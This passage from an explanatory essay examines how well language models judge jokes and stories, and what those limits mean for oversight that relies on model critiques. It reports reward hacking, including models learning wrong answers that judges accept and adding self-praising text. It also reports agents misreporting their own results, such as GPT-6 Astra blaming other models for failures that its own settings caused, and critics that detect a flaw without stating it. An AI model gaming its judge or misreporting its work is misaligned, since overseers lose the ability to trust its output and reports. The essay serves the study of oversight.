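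The preferred stories still have faults. One sample prompt asks for an envoy whose cloak draws stares from the locals. The untrained model at least gave its envoy unusual clothes, but the trained model's story has no cloak, and the locals stare at the envoy's skin instead. A minister also tells her that she is not from Earth, although the Earth Council sent her and the story describes her skin as typical of Earth.

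### How a poor judge can still be useful

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, measured a judge's errors during training. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, solved calculus problems, and a fixed copy of it marked each answer right or wrong. The judge passed roughly 10 per cent of wrong answers and failed roughly 10 per cent of right ones, yet the model kept improving. On average, a right answer earned 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1:

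> average advantage of a right answer = 1 − share of right answers failed − share of wrong answers passed = 0.8

If a model makes random mistakes when judging its own drafts, it still rewards good drafts more than bad ones as long as the rate at which it rejects good drafts and the rate at which it accepts bad ones add up to less than 1. Under that condition, the mistakes slow learning but don't reverse it.

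A judge can be worse at the task than the model it is training. GPT-4o scored 42 per cent on problems from a university integration contest. When Simonds and colleagues used it to judge another model's answers in training, that model's score rose from 50 to 67 per cent. But checking an integral is easier than finding one, and there is no equally simple way to check a story.

Motwani and colleagues prove a related result for comparisons. If training changes the model by a very small step of size β, average quality rises by about:

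> β/2 × generation-verification gap for two drafts

In the earlier example of a model that judged its drafts much worse than a person would, the gap was still positive, at 0.02, so a small training step would improve its writing slightly. The proof covers only the next step. Training changes the drafts, and the model may misjudge the new ones even if it judged the old ones correctly.

### When more training stops helping

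If a judge gives high scores to one kind of bad answer, training makes the model produce more of it. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Simonds and colleagues saw it on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge. Under three of them, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Under the most explicit set, it didn't, and it improved about as much as it did with an exact checker.

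Writing offers more opportunities for such tricks. Motwani and colleagues trained a model using a fixed rubric, with each story scored on its own. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version rose early and then levelled off. Its stories became more repetitive, and one had a string of stray symbols in its first sentence.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes two other tricks, writing at greater length and adding passages that praise or justify the text. In one model trained on single scores, this commentary was equal to 22 per cent of the average response, compared with less than 5 per cent for a model trained by the paper's own method.

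In a further experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained models for 200 steps on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Because of this result, the researchers chose to introduce a new criterion every 100 steps.

A more accurate judge solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a trained model using strong judges that applied the rubric correctly. Under the rubric, the judges preferred its answers to those of the untrained version, but they reversed that preference when they compared the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded covering every point and did too little to penalise wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors. Training against a rubric seems likely to harm fiction in a similar way, even with a judge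 that makes no mistakes, because written criteria capture only part of what readers like.

Changing the target during training can delay the decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that training on rubric scores produced gains that later faded on tasks unlike those in training, and proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria each time. When Motwani and colleagues tried a version of this with separately scored stories, the win rate rose from 57.5 to 65.7 per cent on FictionBench but fell from 61.1 to 55.4 per cent on the other set of prompts. A stronger judge may also be harder to exploit, as GPT-4o was in the calculus experiments. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether models' ability to detect such tricks will improve faster than their ability to find them.

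## What do these gaps mean for oversight that relies on models' critiques?

Developers also want model critics for work other than fiction. A language model can write a long program or research report faster than anyone can check it, and some of this work takes expertise few people have. Researchers call the problem of supervising models on such tasks scalable oversight. One proposed solution is to have a model criticise the work first, so a person only has to judge the criticism. This should be easier, just as confirming a plot hole is easier than finding one.

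Developers can give a critique more or less power over whether work is accepted. In the most cautious arrangement, a person reads both the work and the critique, then decides. A system that needs less human review sends work back when the critic reports a serious flaw and accepts everything else unread. Developers can also turn the critic's verdicts into training rewards, as Motwani and colleagues did with stories. A person who reads the critique can reject a mistaken criticism, but may never learn of a flaw the critic missed.

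Suppose 20 reports in every 100 contain a serious error, and a critic catches 60 per cent of them without raising false alarms. It stops 12 flawed reports and passes 88, of which 8 are flawed. The share of flawed reports falls from 20 to 9 per cent, so the critic is useful, but its approval doesn't guarantee that a report is sound. If its approval also serves as a reward, reward hacking can make the errors the critic misses more common.

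### Producing an answer, recognising a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of oversight. Their models summarised one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

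The researchers trained each model on human examples of both summaries and critiques, so each model was both writer and critic. They then asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages, with or without eight critiques from the best model. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately hidden. People found it 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent with the critiques. The critiques don't seem to have misled people much, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 73 per cent of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71 per cent of the assisted ones.

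The critiques also lowered people's opinion of the model's ordinary summaries. People found fault with 78 per cent of these when they had help, up from 54 per cent without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Many of the extra faults were minor. Even with help, people missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how to compare producing an answer, recognising a flaw and stating it on a single scale. A model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers measure:

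> G = average quality of a single answer
>
> D = average quality of the answer the model thinks less likely to contain a flaw
>
> C = average quality of the answer whose critique a person finds less serious

D − G is the generation-verification gap for two drafts. C − G measures how much the critiques would help a person choose between the answers. D − C is the advantage of the model's verdicts over its critiques. For example, if G is 0.50, D is 0.60 and C is 0.56, a person who relies on the critiques gets only 0.06 of the 0.10 improvement that the model's verdicts would bring.

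All three differences were positive on the summaries. Larger models criticised their own summaries better than smaller models did, even though their summaries had fewer obvious faults. But D − C stayed about the same at every size, so larger models didn't get better at putting into words what their verdicts reflected.

On two simpler tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice questions about a text, D − C was negative. In these tasks, a critique names a wrong digit or answer and a program checks whether the critique is right, so the critic can suggest a doubtful flaw and let the program reject it, which isn't possible with a verdict. A positive D − C also doesn't prove that a model has found a flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might mark a summary down because it recognises the writing style of a labeler whose summaries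 often contain errors, without having identified any error in that summary.

### Where newer critics fail

Newer tests score each step of a critique separately. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models would point out a false premise in a request for recommendations. On average, they noticed the premise only 52 per cent of the time. When they did, most models could usually locate the problem and respond sensibly. The average score for the whole process was 0.44, and the best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, scored 0.53. A model asked only to look for flaws might notice more of them.

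*MMPCBench* (2026), which tests flawed inputs that include images, grades each diagnosis from 0 to 2. A critic of the story about Ilse would get 2 for saying that she no longer owns a car, 1 for a vague remark about her transport and 0 for a complaint about the dog. The benchmark grades diagnoses only for flaws that the model noticed, so a critic that noticed one flaw in ten and explained it perfectly would get full marks for diagnosis. This grade means little without the detection rate.

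A critique can identify an error correctly and still suggest a bad fix. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people criticise machine-written video captions so that a model can rewrite them. Each critique must be accurate (it invents nothing), complete (it finds every error) and constructive (it explains how to fix them). If someone noticed Ilse's car but suggested deleting the first sentence, their critique would be accurate and complete but not constructive.

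The leading models of late 2026 can also misread problems in their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's jobs. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It noticed the failures but presented them as a key finding about what the tested models could do, when its own settings had caused them. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can have all the information it needs about a flaw and still report the wrong one.

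### Does failure with jokes and stories predict failure elsewhere?

The argument from creative writing to oversight goes like this:

1. Oversight by critique needs a critic that notices serious flaws and reports them.
2. Models often fail to notice or report flaws in jokes and stories.
3. The causes of these failures also operate when models criticise other kinds of work.
4. Oversight by critique may therefore fail for that work too.

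The claim about what oversight needs is right if nobody reads the work that the critic approves. It is too strong if a person also checks the work, because people in the summary experiment benefited from a critic that missed a lot. The claim about jokes and stories is well supported, but mostly for models from 2024 and 2025. The claim that the same causes operate elsewhere is the weakest of the three, and the evidence for it depends on the kind of failure.

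A model's poor judgement of funniness is weak evidence about how well it judges other work. A model that picks the less popular caption has misjudged an audience's taste, which has no bearing on whether a program returns the right total. Taste does matter for some supervised work, such as a report that has to emphasise the most important findings. Saunders and colleagues doubt that critiques make sense as a training signal for tasks where people's preferences differ. They add that a strong critic could still be useful there, because each person could decide which of its criticisms matter.

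Plot contradictions are a better guide. The story about Ilse has the same structure as a report that excludes 2024 data in its methods section but relies on a 2024 figure in its conclusion, or a plan that spends the same money twice. In each case, the critic has to connect two distant statements and consider whether anything in between reconciles them. Length may also cause trouble, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the longer fairy tales.

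There are reasons to expect critics to do better on reports than on stories. A person or program can compare a report with its data or run the code behind it, while nothing outside a story can settle whether a character borrowed a car. Developers have also trained models heavily on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers. Reports also lack the talking horses and bluffing characters that a critic could mistake for errors in a story.

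Anyone can follow the story about Ilse, but spotting an error in a technical report, such as a chemistry paper, may take years of study. Training a model can also make its errors harder to spot, whereas the contradictions in the old fairy tales weren't selected for being hard to see. Saunders and colleagues warn that if people don't check a model's answers carefully, the model may learn to write answers that look good to them but contain systematic flaws.

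De Langis and colleagues found that models notice clashes with a story's setting more readily than clashes with a character's traits. Human readers don't show this pattern. The researchers think the models may rely more on general knowledge than on the details of the story. If so, a model critiquing a report should be better at noticing contradictions of common knowledge than contradictions within the report. Nobody has tested this prediction on reports.

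Whatever makes models fail with plot contradictions could therefore well affect other work that has to be consistent. But testing critics directly on that work gives better evidence than comparing it with fiction. The results from *RPCBench* show that detection is also unreliable outside stories.

### Four failures with different remedies

Models' critiques can fail in several ways that need different remedies. A critic may approve a flawed text because it didn't detect the flaw, or it may detect the flaw and not report it. It can also report a flaw that isn't there, and several critics can all miss the same one.

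| Failure | How it might look in the story about Ilse | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is not represented | Nothing in the model's internal states connects the drive with the sale of the car | Better notes, shorter passages, a more capable critic |
| The flaw is represented but not reported | The internal states distinguish the flawed story from a sound one, but the critique praises the ending | More specific questions, training on human critiques, probes |
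| The critic invents a flaw | The critique objects that a sick dog could not recover by June | Quoted evidence and a second check |
| All the critics share a blind spot | Every critic overlooks the car | Outside tests, people, critics with different weaknesses |

Rewording the question won't help a critic that lacks the relevant information. To explain the joke about Tide, for instance, GPT-4o Mini would have needed someone to mention the laundry-pod craze. For long texts, the critic may need notes like those ConWriter keeps. But it is hard to be sure that a model lacks information about a flaw, because a probe can miss information that is present in another form.

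More specific questions can help when the model has the information but doesn't report it. Probes could usually tell de Langis and colleagues' paired stories apart, but the models' average quality ratings for the two versions never differed by more than 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. A supervisor who asks for an overall score could miss almost all of this information. GPT-5.1 rejected more false puns when it had to name the two words involved, so it may be better to require the critic to quote any two statements that conflict.

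Some flaws may be impossible to explain, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't reveal a flaw that the model can't put into words. Training on written criteria carries a related risk, because Spangher and colleagues found that the more a preference model emphasises written criteria, the less it reflects preferences that words don't capture.

Invented flaws are a bigger problem when most of the work is sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports contain a contradiction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 perform as they did on Sclar and colleagues' short stories. Claude would flag 83 of the flawed reports and 279 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. o1 would flag only 18 sound reports, but it would also catch only 42 of the flawed ones and miss the other 58. Claude would be the better choice if people could check each warning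 quickly, and o1 would be better if checking were slow and a missed contradiction did little harm.

Saunders and colleagues' model had to criticise every answer, even a perfect one. To deal with invented flaws, they had the model score each criticism for how likely it was to be valid and helpful, then showed people the highest-scoring ones first. This works only if the model is better at judging criticisms than at making them. Otherwise it will give high scores to the flaws it invented.

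### How much does a second critic add?

Suppose two critics each catch 60 per cent of the flaws in a set of reports, so each misses 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, the share of flaws that both miss is:

> 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

If the critics are identical, they miss the same flaws and the share stays at 0.40. For critics between these extremes, let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent critics and 1 for identical ones:

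> share that both miss = 0.16 + 0.24 × r

With a correlation of 0.5, the two critics together miss 28 per cent, so adding the second helps only half as much as adding an independent one would.

Adding more critics helps even less if some flaws are invisible to all of them. Suppose no critic can see 30 per cent of the flaws, and each independently catches six in seven of the others, or 60 per cent of all flaws. Two such critics together miss about 31 per cent, and ten still miss 30 per cent. If the critics had no shared blind spot and each independently caught 60 per cent of all flaws, ten would miss only about one flaw in 10,000. A developer who knew only that each critic catches 60 per cent couldn't tell whether the critics shared a blind spot.

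Adding a second critic also adds false alarms. If two critics each wrongly flag 31 per cent of sound reports, and do so independently, together they will flag 52 per cent. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to about 10 per cent, but would let through any flaw that only one caught.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserted errors into research papers and had AI systems review them. It used one of these systems, OpenAIReview, to compare Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the pooled results of a group of cheaper models. All three flagged just under a third of what at least one of them flagged (an overlap of 0.316). The paper calls them fairly complementary.

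The overlap alone can't show whether their misses are independent. If three independent critics each caught a share p of the errors, their expected overlap would be:

> p³ ÷ (1 − (1 − p)³)

This gives 0.31 if each critic catches two-thirds of the errors, close to the published 0.316, but only 0.08 if each catches 40 per cent. The published overlap could therefore come from good critics that are independent or from weaker ones that tend to catch the same errors. The overlap also leaves out any error that all the critics missed, and those errors matter most when looking for a shared blind spot.

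The same researchers found that human reviewers and the AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs. This is a reason to keep people involved, since they may notice what the models miss. But reviewers don't all look for the same things, so the disagreement could reflect priorities more than ability.

Agreement among critics is not evidence that they are right. *MMPCBench* uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to grade other models' critiques. These judges agree well (kappa of 0.70), but they would also agree if all three had accepted the same bad diagnosis. The models that Fettach and colleagues tested on funny cards agreed more with one another than with the players.

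### When a model compares its own work with a person's

Oversight sometimes requires a model to choose between its own work and someone else's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-4.1 and Claude similarly overrated machine-written jokes in the Oogiri study. A system that let such a model choose would tend to replace good human work with worse machine work.

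The causes of apparent self-preference in stories could apply here too, but the models may also fail to identify what Epoch AI wants. In the October tests, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of the group's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. A model that favors charts with more information would prefer the cluttered one no matter who had drawn it.

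A model's account of its own success also needs checking against a measured result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Owen and Bye didn't have to rely on such claims because they could measure how much each technique improved a model.

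### Why critics may still be good enough

A critic can be much worse than a careful person and still improve the work, as the small Qwen models did when they chose among their own stories. Saunders and colleagues found positive values of both D − G and C − G on nearly every task their models could do at all. Jiang and colleagues seldom found a significant gain when models chose among their own answers. Training may partly explain the difference, since Saunders and colleagues trained their models on human judgements and critiques, while Jiang and colleagues only gave theirs a few examples in the prompt.

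A modest amount of human data can also correct some of a critic's mistakes, as a few thousand of the voters' choices did for GPT-4o's ranking of captions. A company could collect a similar number of its own editors' decisions, which might teach a critic to prefer uncluttered charts. This is most likely to work when the critic already detects the relevant qualities but weighs them wrongly. It probably won't help a critic that can't follow a long argument.

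Outside checks are the best remedy for a shared blind spot because they don't depend on any model's judgement. A test can show that a program returns the wrong total even if every critic has approved it. A spreadsheet can show that a plan allocates the same money twice, and a search of the original data can show that a quoted figure isn't there. Many reports contain claims like these, so people could save their time for the parts that no program can check. In a story, a program could track who owns what but couldn't establish that the ending is moving.

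Developers can also measure how much a critic misses by planting errors in sound work, as Sclar and colleagues did with fairy tales, and counting how many the critic finds. If it catches 60 of 100, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so people should also read a random sample of the work that the critic approved. In the earlier example, 9 per cent of approved reports were still flawed, so a careful reader of 200 approved reports would expect to find about 18 flawed ones.
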